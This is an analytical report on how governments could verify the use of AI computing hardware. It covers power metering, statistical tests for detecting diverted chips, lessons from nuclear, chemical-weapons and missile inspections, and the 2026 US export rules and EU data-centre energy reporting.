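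Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much computation an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. On one Nvidia A100, an older chip, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, mostly because of the number format. An operator can do the declared work in a way that uses little energy, let the verifier assume it used more, and use the difference for hidden work. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. With the strictest additional checks, such as re-running declared work under the same operating conditions, the figure fell to 0.059.

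These are upper limits, and newer chips may behave differently. Even so, 5.9% of the example campus would be slightly more than the 5,040 chips that the operator has diverted. The measurements came from a single chip, so the ambiguity remains even when the unit is one chip. An operator could use the same trick on every chip on the campus.

### Meters on chips or on the site

Baker and colleagues nevertheless expect smaller errors from metering chips than from metering a whole site. A site's electricity meter also counts the power used by processors, network equipment and cooling, which the verifier has to estimate and subtract. As a rule of thumb, a site draws twice the power of its chips, so this other equipment uses as much power as all 100,800 chips. If the verifier's estimate were off by 5%, the error would equal the power of 5,040 chips, which is the full number diverted.

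Metering each chip takes far more equipment than metering a whole site. According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a site, but precise readings for each chip might require redesigning the server to put a device between every chip and its power supply. The example campus would need 100,800 of these devices, and both the operator and the verifier would have to trust them. Metering each server or rack would be a compromise between the two.

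Counters inside the chips could avoid some of this work, but they are further from being ready to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates power metering at the site as ready for coarse detection, but secure metering on the chip as still needing research. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and four more years to deploy them widely enough. Ansari also noted in April that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power data.

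In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* to test whether a site's power readings can reveal training. Training alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, and this rhythm shows in the site's power use. When the operator didn't try to hide training, the detector found at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of runs. In small experiments, this disguise also forced the operator to use 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model.

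This result is encouraging for large diversions, but it is little evidence that a meter would detect a diversion of 5%. In the simulation, the hidden training run used 90% of the site's peak AI power. The comparison site, which the detector was supposed to pass as normal, already had four small training runs that used 5% between them. In a site meter's readings, 5,000 diverted chips might look like normal use. A meter on each hall would do better if the operator put the whole project in one hall, where it would dominate the readings. If the operator took 5% of every hall, the diversion would be as hard to detect with hall meters as with a site meter.

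### One test or twenty

To calculate the effect of dividing a campus into halls, we can round the campus to 100,000 chips, with 5,000 in each of its 20 halls, and suppose the operator diverts 5,000 chips in place for the whole reporting period. The verifier estimates, in chips, how much computing the declared work leaves unexplained. On an honest campus this estimate should average zero, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 5% of the total, or 5,000 chips.

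The verifier must first decide when to raise an alarm. If honest operators are to face false alarms in only 5% of periods, the alarm level has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or about 8,200 chips. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, give the chance of detection as

Φ(M/σ − U)

where M is the amount diverted, σ is the standard deviation, U is the alarm level in standard deviations, and Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point. Here M/σ is 1, and Φ(1 − 1.645) is 26%. The diversion is smaller than the alarm level, so the verifier notices it only when the measurement error happens to push the estimate up.

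Now suppose the verifier measures each hall separately, also with a 5% error, and the operator takes 250 chips from each hall. If the errors are independent, the verifier can use the 20 results in two ways. It can test each hall alone and raise an alarm if any of them exceeds its limit. To keep the chance of a false alarm across the campus at 5%, each hall's false-alarm rate must be 0.26%, so the alarm level is about 700 chips per hall. Or it can add up the 20 results and test the sum. Independent errors partly cancel, so the sum has a standard deviation of 250 × √20, or about 1,120 chips.

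| What the verifier tests | Alarm level | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| One campus measurement | 8,200 chips | 26% |
| Each of 20 halls separately | 700 chips in any hall | 52% |
| Sum of 20 halls, independent errors | 1,840 chips | 99.8% |
| Sum of 20 halls, one shared error | 8,200 chips | 26% |

Testing each hall separately wastes information. With 250 chips missing from each hall, most of the 20 estimates will be somewhat high but below 700, so the verifier will dismiss each one. Adding them up shows that they are high as a group. Averaging the rough power readings of 59 racks would help in the same way. If the errors were independent, the average would have an error of only 0.65%, and a 5% loss would be obvious.

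Independence is the weak point of this calculation. If the same mistake affects every hall, adding the results also adds up the mistake, and the chance of detection falls back to 26%. Even a small shared error does harm. If each hall's error remains 5% in total but 1 percentage point of it is common to all halls, the sum detects the diversion 96% of the time. If the common part is 3 points, the figure is 48%. (Independent and shared errors combine as squares, so a shared error of 3% leaves an independent one of 4%.)

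Many errors in compute accounting would probably be shared across halls. The verifier would assume the same utilization for every hall that runs the same work, and the same energy efficiency for the chips. Meters from one maker may have the same fault. An operator who finds a way to raise utilization will use it everywhere. In these cases, 20 meters are hardly better than one, and the verifier would gain more from an independent check of the assumptions, such as re-running some of the work. Random faults in individual meters and differences in cooling power between halls do cancel out.

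### What nuclear accountants found

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with liquids and powders, which they have to measure rather than count. They call the difference between the expected and measured stock "material unaccounted for", and it is rarely exactly zero, even at a plant where nothing has been diverted.

Avenhaus and Zamir treat the problem as a game between an inspector, who chooses a test, and an operator, who decides how to spread a diversion over several balances. If errors follow a normal distribution of known size and the inspector cares only about the overall chance of detection, the best test uses only the sum of the balances. The operator does best to divert more where the measurements are less accurate. With 20 halls measured equally accurately, this means taking the same amount from each, as in the example.

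The same logic applies to time. *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems* (Avenhaus and Frick, 1974) proves that one balance for a whole year gives a higher overall chance of detection than separate tests of several shorter periods. The proof assumes independent measurement errors, a fixed chance of a false alarm for the year, and a total error in measuring the flow of material that doesn't depend on how the inspector divides the year. In some cases, as the number of periods grows, the chance of detection falls toward the false-alarm rate, where the tests are no better than raising alarms at random.

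In the 20-hall example, the chance of detection rose from 26% to 52% because 20 independent measurements replaced one poor one, not because the verifier tested the halls separately. With the same 20 measurements, the chance of detection is 99.8% if the verifier tests the total but only 52% if it tests each hall separately, which is consistent with the theory. These results favor measuring in detail and then testing the total.

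The advice changes if the diversion isn't spread evenly. If the operator takes 1,250 chips from one hall, a test of that hall would detect this about 99% of the time, but a test of the sum only 30%. A verifier can use both tests and allow each half of the false alarms. The test of the sum would still detect the diversion of 5,000 evenly spread chips 99% of the time, and the hall tests would detect the diversion of 1,250 chips from one hall 98% of the time. Testing only the sum is best against an operator who knows the test and spreads the diversion accordingly, but a real operator may need its chips close together to train a large model.

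Testing each hall separately also narrows the search after an alarm. Inspectors have 70 racks to examine in one hall, instead of 1,400 across the campus.

### Early detection

*Decision Procedures for Material Balance Sequences* (Avenhaus, 1984) gives nuclear accounting two aims, a high probability of detection and a short expected time until detection. These aims conflict. Suppose the campus operator diverts 5,000 chips for a year, and the verifier draws up an account every quarter, each with an independent error of 5%. If the chance of a false alarm over the year is held at 5%, adding up the four accounts at the end of the year gives a 64% chance of detection, while testing each quarter separately gives 37%. But the quarterly tests have an 11% chance of detecting the diversion after three months, before the annual test takes place.

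Short periods make brief, large diversions much easier to detect. If the operator instead diverts 20,000 chips for a single quarter, it gets the same amount of computing. The annual test still has a 64% chance of detecting this, while the quarterly tests have a 96% chance. AI developers usually want results quickly, so such diversions may be more likely. A training run is also hard to undo, because the operator can copy the finished model and keep it elsewhere.

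More frequent tests don't always lead to earlier detection. In a numerical example by Avenhaus and Frick, the expected time until detection fell as the number of periods grew, then rose again because each test had become so weak. They recommend setting a minimum chance of detection and choosing as many periods as that minimum allows. Avenhaus and Zamir add that an operator may stop a diversion halfway if an early result looks dangerous. When early detection matters, their inspector no longer waits for the final sum and sometimes raises an alarm after the first period.

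Burr, in *Material Balance Areas and Frequencies For Large Reprocessing Plants*, recommends frequent balances over small areas, down to single tanks where possible, though others in the field prefer large balances. Measurement error grows with the amount of material processed, so a large plant's annual balance is too uncertain to reveal a slow loss, while each small balance has a small error. Burr concedes that a slow, steady diversion would still be difficult to detect. The recommendation is compatible with the older proofs, because inspectors can add up small balances but can't recover the details from a single annual figure.

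### The price of false alarms

A verifier can raise the chance of detection at any level of detail by accepting more false alarms. If the 20 halls each had a 5% false-alarm rate, the hall tests would detect the evenly spread diversion 99.8% of the time, the same rate as testing the sum. But an honest campus would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in each period.

The number of false alarms grows with the number of units tested. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. If such a probe misclassified 3% of the chips that were being used as declared, one round of readings would wrongly flag 2,850 of the 95,000 such chips on the campus. Repeating the readings would help only if the errors fell on different chips each time. Even with a single test per campus each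 quarter and a 5% false-alarm rate, a verifier overseeing 100 campuses that had diverted nothing would have to investigate about five of them every quarter.

How much detection is enough depends partly on the penalty. In the model by Avenhaus and Zamir, an operator compares the gain from an undetected violation with the loss from a detected one. Leaving aside what false alarms cost the operator, the chance of detection that deters a violation is

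1 / (1 + b)

where b is the loss divided by the gain. If being caught costs three times as much as success is worth, a 25% chance of detection is enough, and the single campus test just reaches it. If the loss only equals the gain, the verifier needs 50%, which the separate hall tests barely provide. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from a secret model might put b far below 1. At b = 0.1, even a 90% chance of detection would not deter it.

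## How have nuclear, chemical and missile inspections limited the detail they ask for?

Nuclear, chemical and missile inspections all accommodate secrets that governments and companies would not give up, but each system limits detail differently. The IAEA receives fairly detailed accounts of nuclear material but may not show them to other states. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, many factories report a range instead of an exact amount. Under the START treaties, the United States and Russia exchanged lists of individual missiles but made little more than totals public.

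### The minimum necessary

Nuclear inspections in most countries follow a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Paragraph 8 allows the IAEA to require only the minimum information it needs for its work. For each facility, this includes the location, purpose and nominal capacity, the general layout of important equipment, and the procedures for measuring and counting nuclear material. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to places the state and the IAEA have agreed on in advance. The IAEA may not pass what it learns to any other state or company, and it needs the consent of the states concerned even to publish a summary.

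Paragraph 8 also covers design information that a state considers too sensitive to hand over. If the state asks, inspectors must read it on the state's premises, where it has to remain available for them to check again. According to an IAEA guide for designers of enrichment plants, these plants can keep such documents in a store sealed by both the IAEA and the state, so that neither can open it without the other noticing.

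A compute verifier could copy these arrangements almost unchanged. For example, the wiring plan of a large training cluster could stay in a sealed cabinet on the campus. But requiring inspectors to ask only for the minimum protects a company only if the minimum is small. An inspector can account for uranium with little more than its weight, composition and location, whereas a verifier trying to detect reallocation in place needs to know what the chips have been doing, which is the information many companies most want to hide.

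The model text also limits the time inspectors spend at a plant, using a weighted unit much like the H100-equivalent. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one "effective kilogram". For uranium enriched to at least 1%, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, which is the share of uranium-235. A tonne of reactor fuel enriched to 4% therefore counts as 1,000 × 0.04² = 1.6 effective kilograms, while a tonne at 90%, which is suitable for weapons, counts as 810. A plant that never holds more than five effective kilograms, or processes more than five in a year, gets at most one routine inspection a year. For reactors, the limit averages 50 person-days each. A compute agreement could tie inspection days to TPP in the same way, although a rack's importance also depends on which other racks it works with.

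Nuclear inspections have one exception that would be dangerous to copy for compute. A state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses that its commitments don't forbid, such as submarine reactors. It must tell the IAEA the total quantity and composition of this material but doesn't have to share classified information about its use. Governments would probably want the same treatment for their intelligence agencies' chips. The exempt data halls would then be a convenient place for prohibited training, since the total number of chips wouldn't reveal it.

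### From the plant down to the single item

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) defines several levels of nuclear accounts. Most facilities are a single material balance area, which contains key measurement points where the operator can measure the material. The basic unit in reports is the batch, a quantity of material that fits one description. A batch may be a single item, such as a fuel assembly.

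| Level | At a power reactor | What the IAEA routinely receives | Possible counterpart in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | The plant | Design information | Campus |
| Material balance area | Usually the whole plant | Arrivals, departures and stock | Campus or hall |
| Key measurement point | Fresh fuel store, core, spent fuel pond | The stock at each point, but not movements between points | Hall, storeroom or loading dock |
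| Batch or item | Fuel assembly | A list at each stocktaking, about once a year | Rack or chip |

Reports on arrivals and departures are due within 30 days of the end of the month. Movements inside the area are not reported, but operators typically record them. In a guide for states, the IAEA (2016) notes that operators keep separate balances for places such as the reactor core and the spent fuel pond, which helps them find where a loss occurred. Inspectors can read these more detailed records on site.

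An operator of a compute campus could likewise report the campus total every month, list its racks once a year, and keep a daily record of moves between halls that inspectors could read on site. Anyone who obtained the monthly reports would see only the total.

Chips suit this kind of accounting well because inspectors can count them exactly. At a plant that holds only separate items, the IAEA normally expects no difference between the plant's records and its stock, so even one missing item needs an explanation.

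But a material balance checks only the stock, so it can't detect hardware being put to another use without being moved. Uranium removed in March will still be missing when inspectors count the stock in December, but diverted hours of computing leave no shortfall because they were never part of the stock.

The IAEA also lets a state combine small users, such as hospitals with uranium shielding in their equipment, into one "catch-all" area, although each location must still keep its own inventory. Companies with a few racks could benefit from a similar arrangement, since others would see only the group's total. But racks could then move between companies in the group without changing the reported total.

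### A border around a secret process

A smaller accounting unit can protect a secret, although the earlier examples assumed that it reveals more. Under paragraph 46 of the IAEA model text, a state can, if it asks, have a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors can then measure the material entering and leaving that step. If 500 kg of uranium go in and 480 kg come out, 20 kg should still be inside, and the operator does not have to explain what the machines do with the uranium. At stocktaking, the operator might empty the step so that inspectors could measure the remainder outside.

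A company with its own chip design could ask for a similar boundary around one hall. Inspectors could check seals and count the chips that enter and leave through the doors, without seeing how the company cools or connects the chips inside.

Counting the chips that enter and leave a data hall would work well for detecting the removal of hardware, but it would not show what the hall produced. Uranium that enters a process has to come out or stay inside, whereas a finished model can leave through a fiber-optic cable without changing the chip count. The verifier would also need to meter power or network traffic at the hall's boundary, and those readings can be interpreted in the several ways that Baker and colleagues describe.

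### Inside the centrifuge halls

The closest nuclear parallel to a data hall is a centrifuge enrichment plant. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235, and a plant connects many of them into cascades. The same machines can make reactor fuel or weapons material. *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Laughter, McCowan and colleagues, 2012) lists three things inspectors have to detect: diversion of declared uranium, secret production of extra low-enriched uranium, and any production of highly enriched uranium. Declared machines can be used for secret production, much as declared chips can be reallocated in place.

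Owners of centrifuge enrichment plants at first wanted to keep inspectors out of the halls, because seeing the machines might help a visitor copy them. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview published by the US national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors were refused entry to the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. They could stand outside, he explains, but from there they could not give any assurance that uranium was not being diverted or enriched to higher levels. The countries with centrifuge technology then negotiated a common approach with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority.

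The negotiators considered many degrees of access. For a planned US plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981) narrowed 290 combinations of instruments, locations and procedures to 84 practicable ones, and then to 10 candidate strategies. In the most open arrangements, inspectors would install and check their own radiation monitors in the cascade halls. In others, the plant's staff would replace sealed parts while inspectors verified the equipment remotely. Staff could also carry sealed instruments through the hall while the inspector waited outside. Gordon and colleagues considered this the hardest option technically, and possibly impracticable, because the inspector would need proof of where each reading came from.

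The agreed approach lets inspectors in only occasionally and without warning. According to the IAEA guide, they use this "limited frequency unannounced access" to look for changes in the cascades and for new valves or points where someone could withdraw uranium. They may also measure radiation and take samples. A plant can set fixed routes and put up visual barriers to hide the centrifuge technology. As a last resort, it can cover equipment if keeping inspectors out of a particular spot doesn't keep the technology hidden.

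In a data hall, inspectors could follow a similar route and look for new network cables between racks the operator had declared separate. But an occasional visit can reveal much less about past misuse there than in a centrifuge hall. Rearranging a cascade requires changes to pipes and valves, and uranium leaves particles behind. Since 1996, the IAEA has sampled surfaces in centrifuge halls to detect enrichment above the declared level. A chip that has finished a secret job and returned to its declared work leaves nothing comparable for inspectors to sample.

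The IAEA also has a counterpart to compute accounting, based on separative work, a measure of the effort a plant has put into separating uranium isotopes. At some plants, inspectors compare the separative work needed for the declared output with the plant's design capacity. If a plant could have done 1,000 units of work in a year and its declared output required 700, inspectors would want to know whether the remaining capacity had really gone unused. They can also measure the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and under the model approach for centrifuge plants they aim to verify at least 20% of this flow, chosen at random. A compute verifier has no material flow to measure and depends much more on the operator's records.

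### Managed access

The IAEA's Additional Protocol, introduced in 1997, gives inspectors access to more places so they can look for undeclared nuclear activities. Inspectors must normally give 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough if they are already at the site. The preamble to the UK's version calls for "every precaution" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets (UK government, 2024).

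Article 7 of the protocol turns this aim into a right to managed access. A state can ask for limits on a visit to protect commercial secrets, to keep weapons-related knowledge from spreading, or to meet safety and security needs. It can also tell the IAEA in advance where it may want such limits. But the limits must still allow the IAEA to establish credibly that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. If a company wants to hide a machine behind a curtain, for example, the state and the inspectors have to find another way to check that the machine isn't part of any undeclared nuclear activity.

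Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member state can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another. The inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

Most of these measures would suit a count of racks. A company could cover labels that show customers' names, hide its cooling design and let inspectors choose 59 racks at random. Logging off the computers would defeat a check on workloads, though, because inspectors need to verify what the computers are doing. The company would have to show them some evidence of the work, such as a power trace or a re-run of part of a job, while hiding the customer's data and the model's weights.

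### Declarations in a mailbox

Mailbox declarations are meant to make surprise visits more useful by committing the operator to a detailed statement beforehand. The IAEA guide for states gives the example of a fuel factory that files its receipts, material in process, products and shipments in an electronic mailbox every day. The operator cannot change or remove an entry after filing it. Inspectors then arrive at short notice, on randomly chosen days, and compare the entries with what they find.

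Mailbox entries may go to the IAEA over a secure connection or stay at the plant until an inspector collects them. If they stay at the plant, the operator can make very detailed statements without sending them abroad every day. Mailboxes also reduce the number of days inspectors need on site to reach the same level of verification. They supplement the state's official reports, which can remain less detailed.

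A data center could use this system, with few changes, to track the movement of its chips. It would record every rack's position each day, and inspectors would visit at random to check whether the latest entry was true. Cryptographic commitments could prevent later changes to the entries without revealing them.

Workloads need a different kind of check. Suppose an operator diverts a rack for 18 days in a year and inspectors come on 12 random days. Even if any visit during the diversion were certain to expose it, the chance of catching it would be only 1 − (1 − 18/365)^12, or about 45%. Inspectors would do better to select entries for past hours and ask for proof of the work done then, so that a visit in December could still test what happened in March. The mailbox would stop the operator from rewriting those entries, but it can't guarantee that they were true when submitted.

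### Ranges instead of exact amounts

The Chemical Weapons Convention divides chemicals into schedules according to their danger and their ordinary uses. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons such as sarin and their closest ingredients, and allows only very small quantities for permitted purposes. Industrial plants mostly handle less restricted chemicals, and the convention's Verification Annex asks for different levels of precision:

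| Chemicals | Example | What a plant site declares about a year's output |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in dyes and to make mustard gas | The amount |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and once as a weapon | 30–200, 200–1,000, 1,000–10,000, 10,000–100,000 or over 100,000 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals above a threshold | Many ordinary products | Under 1,000, 1,000–10,000 or over 10,000 tonnes |

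States also declare national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals. In a country with a single producer, the total would be that company's output, so declaring it could reveal what the ranges are meant to hide. The campus with two tenants had the same problem.

Ranges this wide would be useless for balancing an account of chips, since even rounding the count to the nearest 10,000 could hide nearly 139 racks. Chemical inspectors can accept this imprecision because they don't try to account for every tonne of phosgene. At Schedule 3 plants, they mainly verify that the site's activities fit the declaration and that the site isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals. They can judge the plant's rough size from a declared range, and chemical analysis can reveal a forbidden substance whatever the plant's output.

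A compute agreement could borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's practice of asking for more precision where the danger is greater. For example, operators might have to list each rack in a large training cluster individually but could report isolated servers in ranges. Phosgene always belongs to Schedule 3, but an operator could move isolated servers into the more dangerous category between two reports by connecting them. The verifier would therefore have to check that servers declared as isolated are still isolated.

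The convention's Confidentiality Annex also entitles member states, which include almost every country, to receive each other's declarations routinely, while the IAEA keeps each state's nuclear accounts from other states. This makes the ranges more valuable to companies. The annex restricts access to confidential information according to its classification and the reader's need to know. Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, must sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. But the annex exempts the OPCW from liability for its staff's breaches, so a company whose secret leaked might get no compensation from the organisation.

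### Missile by missile

The START treaties limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. START I, in force from 1994 to 2009, included a memorandum listing the missiles and launchers at each base by type, and the base's coordinates. Mobile missiles, which are easier to hide, also had individual identification numbers. Its successor, New START, in force from 2011 to 2026, extended these numbers to all the long-range missiles and heavy bombers it covered. The two governments updated the treaty's database every six months and notified each other of many changes within days.

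The other government received these details, but the public saw much less. Under START I, each side could publish the initial September 1990 figures, but not the coordinates or site diagrams unless both agreed. Under New START, the US State Department regularly published both countries' totals for deployed missiles and bombers, for warheads, and for launchers.

When New START inspectors arrived at a missile base, their hosts told them how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design. Each side could make up to ten such visits a year. If a tenth of the missiles at every base had carried an undeclared warhead, ten checks would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one. Similarly, a company could give inspectors the workload of each rack when they reached the campus, and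 let them choose which racks to test.

New START inspectors had an easier job than inspectors would have at a data center. The treaty allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, while the example campus has about 200 times as many chips. Adding a warhead to a missile also takes a crew and special equipment, so the hosts could hardly change their declared numbers while the inspectors were choosing which missile to inspect. A data center operator could change its workloads more easily, so it would have to file the list of workloads before the visit, even if inspectors could read it only on arrival.

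The treaties protected warhead designs and military plans. Missile bases have no paying customers, so negotiators never had to worry that one customer would learn what another paid. A state also cannot take its data back if an agreement fails. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, each side had already received 12 years of detailed information about the other's forces.

### Leaks

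The best-known accidental disclosure of a nuclear declaration happened before the document reached the IAEA. In 2009, the US Government Printing Office published a 266-page draft, marked "highly confidential", that listed civilian nuclear sites. The president had sent it to Congress for review. A compute declaration might also pass through ministries, legislatures and contractors, where secrecy rules for international inspectors would not prevent mistakes.

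Inspection bodies have had confidentiality breaches. In 2012, the IAEA confirmed that hackers had stolen contact details of outside experts from an old server. In 2018, the Dutch government expelled four Russian intelligence officers, whom it accused of trying to break into the OPCW's Wi-Fi network from a car parked nearby. Internal OPCW documents about its investigation of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, were also leaked. The OPCW's inquiry into the leaks concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had breached their confidentiality obligations.

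None of these cases involved an inspector selling a factory's secrets to a competitor. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a theft might never become public. The most damaging known theft of centrifuge designs came from inside the industry. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco and took the designs to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its enrichment program.

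## What level of detail do current rules and draft agreements on compute require?

US rules mainly cover who uses AI chips, and the EU scheme covers how much energy a site uses. Neither the US nor the EU requires an operator to list its chips rack by rack. The most detailed list of hardware is in a draft treaty that no government has adopted.

### The November 2026 US rule

For years, US export controls covered where chips were shipped but mostly not who used them over a network. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power through the cloud is not subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shanghai could therefore rent chips in Malaysia even if shipping those chips to Shanghai would have required a license.

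The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. It requires a license when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data center that supplies a "significant" volume of computing to restricted customers. Restricted customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), equal to about 758 H100s. A full Rubin rack has a TPP of about 10.1 million, so a data center can rent one rack to restricted customers without exceeding the threshold, but not two.

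A campus total would almost never be enough to demonstrate compliance. The example campus with 144,000 Rubin chips has a TPP of about 20 billion, and the threshold is 0.06% of that. Its operator could rent 99.9% of the chips to American and European companies and still need a license, because the other 0.1% would fill two racks, which exceed the threshold. The total would be enough only if the campus had no more than 85 Rubin chips.

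To show that it is below the threshold, the operator needs a list of its customers, with the capacity each one uses and the location of each one's ultimate parent company. The name on the contract may not be enough, since a customer registered in Singapore can belong to a company in Beijing. The rule requires data centers, chip factories and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership. Failing to ask doesn't excuse them, because US export law treats being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it.

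Even a complete customer list would not always be enough, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software online retailers use to suggest products. An operator that relies on this exemption has to know how its customers use their chips. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 500 Rubin chips for its recommender system and later uses 100 of them to train a language model. Those 100 chips have a TPP of 14 million, so the operator now needs a license, although the customer and the number of chips are the same.

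The threshold also doesn't account for the amount of work done, because TPP measures only speed. A restricted customer could rent 85 Rubin chips all year without reaching the threshold. At half their peak 8-bit speed, the chips would perform about 2.3 × 10^25 operations in that time, 23 times the limit on a training run in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

### Linked data centers

An operator cannot avoid the rule simply by spreading restricted customers over several sites. The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. If five linked sites each supply 40 Rubin chips to restricted customers, each supplies 5.6 million TPP, less than half the threshold, but together they supply 28 million. The group would need a license even though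 a separate declaration for each site would show that site in compliance.

The declaration would therefore have to describe the connections between sites, because neither a campus nor a cloud region is the right accounting unit for every operator. A large cloud company may balance work among sites on several continents, and its whole network might count as linked. A smaller company may have two buildings on one campus whose computers are not connected. Connections are harder to check than the number of chips because an operator can change many of them in software. An operator near the threshold would also have a reason to describe its sites as separate.

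Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they supply to restricted customers from the rest. This would make compliance much easier to show. If a company put all its restricted customers in one unlinked building with 80 Rubin chips, the building's total would prove compliance without a list of tenants. But anyone who read that total would know whose chips they were, and the company could not use idle chips in that building for its other customers.

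### What companies have to report in November's scheme

The November rule mainly creates a license requirement, and an operator with no restricted customers does not have to regularly file a list of its hardware. The government sees details when someone applies for a license or when it investigates. An operator must check whether it needs a license when it buys or transfers chips, and again if it later starts supplying significant computing to restricted customers. Data centers that were already doing so when the rule took effect on November 19, 2026, have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

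The rule does attach reporting to one exemption. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent can receive chips in these countries without one if the exporter, or whoever else transfers the chips, files reports with the US government. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a license for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can receive without one.

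The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps license applications confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing them is in the national interest. Companies that comment on the rule have to protect their own secrets. They can file a confidential version with a filename beginning "BC" and a public one beginning "P", and the Bureau of Industry and Security will treat a file with any other name as public. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be key issues in these comments. A company arguing that its sites should not count as linked may have to describe its network.

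### The January 2026 US rule

The January rule on exports to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), accounts for chips by product and shipment. It covers chips such as Nvidia's H200. An applicant must give the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power use. It must also state how many of the chips it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States, because the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers. If US customers had received a million H200s, for example, China and Macau together could receive up to 500,000.

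The most sensitive part is a list of remote end users. If a Chinese cloud company is to receive the chips, the applicant must name every intended cloud customer located in, or with a parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. For a cloud company in China, that could be nearly all its customers. The applicant has to get the names from the buyer or another party to the deal, so a chip supplier may learn who the cloud company's customers are. The names then go to BIS and the other US agencies that review the application, so a Chinese company's customers are also disclosed to a rival state.

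The list does not have to show how much capacity each user rents, so it would help an official find a prohibited military user but not tell whether a permitted company was using ten chips or ten thousand. The January rule has no threshold for each user, so applying it doesn't require this figure. The November rule does have one, and it requires an operator to know how much capacity each user rents as well as the user's name.

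Timing is another weakness. Applicants submit their certifications before the chips leave the United States, and the list covers intended users. A cloud company may sign up many others during the years it uses the chips. It must still keep prohibited users out, and it needs BIS's agreement to share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone the license didn't name. But these are promises about future conduct, and the rule sets no schedule for updating the list.

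Some of the hardware checks are stricter. An independent US laboratory must examine every shipment, although it may choose a representative sample to test. Sampling makes sense here because the laboratory can confirm, without testing every chip, that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared, but it can't show where they end up. The rule also does not require serial numbers, so an inspector who later counted H200s in a Chinese data hall could not match them to the license from this filing alone.

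BIS estimates that completing its general license application takes 29.7 minutes on average. Tracing the parent companies of a large cloud company's customers would surely take longer.

### The European Union's energy reports

EU law requires much more regular reports, though not about AI. Under a 2023 directive and the 2024 regulation that details it, a data center must report if its computing equipment has at least 500 kW of installed power, unless the site is used only for defense or civil protection. By the earlier estimates, a Rubin rack needs about 225 kW of installed power, so three racks would be enough to reach the threshold.

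Once a year, operators report each data center's location, owner, floor area, installed computing power, energy and water use, data traffic, and server and storage capacity. They do not have to count AI chips or name their tenants. These reports would be a poor basis for a compute agreement because the same number of megawatts can supply very different amounts of computing.

National governments and the European Commission receive figures for each site, but the EU's public database shows only totals and averages for member states and for the Union as a whole. The directive tells operators to make the information public, except for trade secrets and other confidential information. The later regulation, however, makes all figures for individual data centers confidential. Technology companies and their trade associations influenced this outcome by asking for such protection when the Commission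 was preparing the regulation.

Publishing some of these figures could hurt a company commercially. Suppose a site has 100 MW of installed computing power and its equipment used 438 GWh last year. That is an average of 50 MW over the year's 8,760 hours, or about half the site's capacity. A competitor might conclude that the site's owner was short of customers. The installed power alone would reveal much less, especially if planning documents already give it. The clause protects every field, although the Commission could have published some and withheld others.

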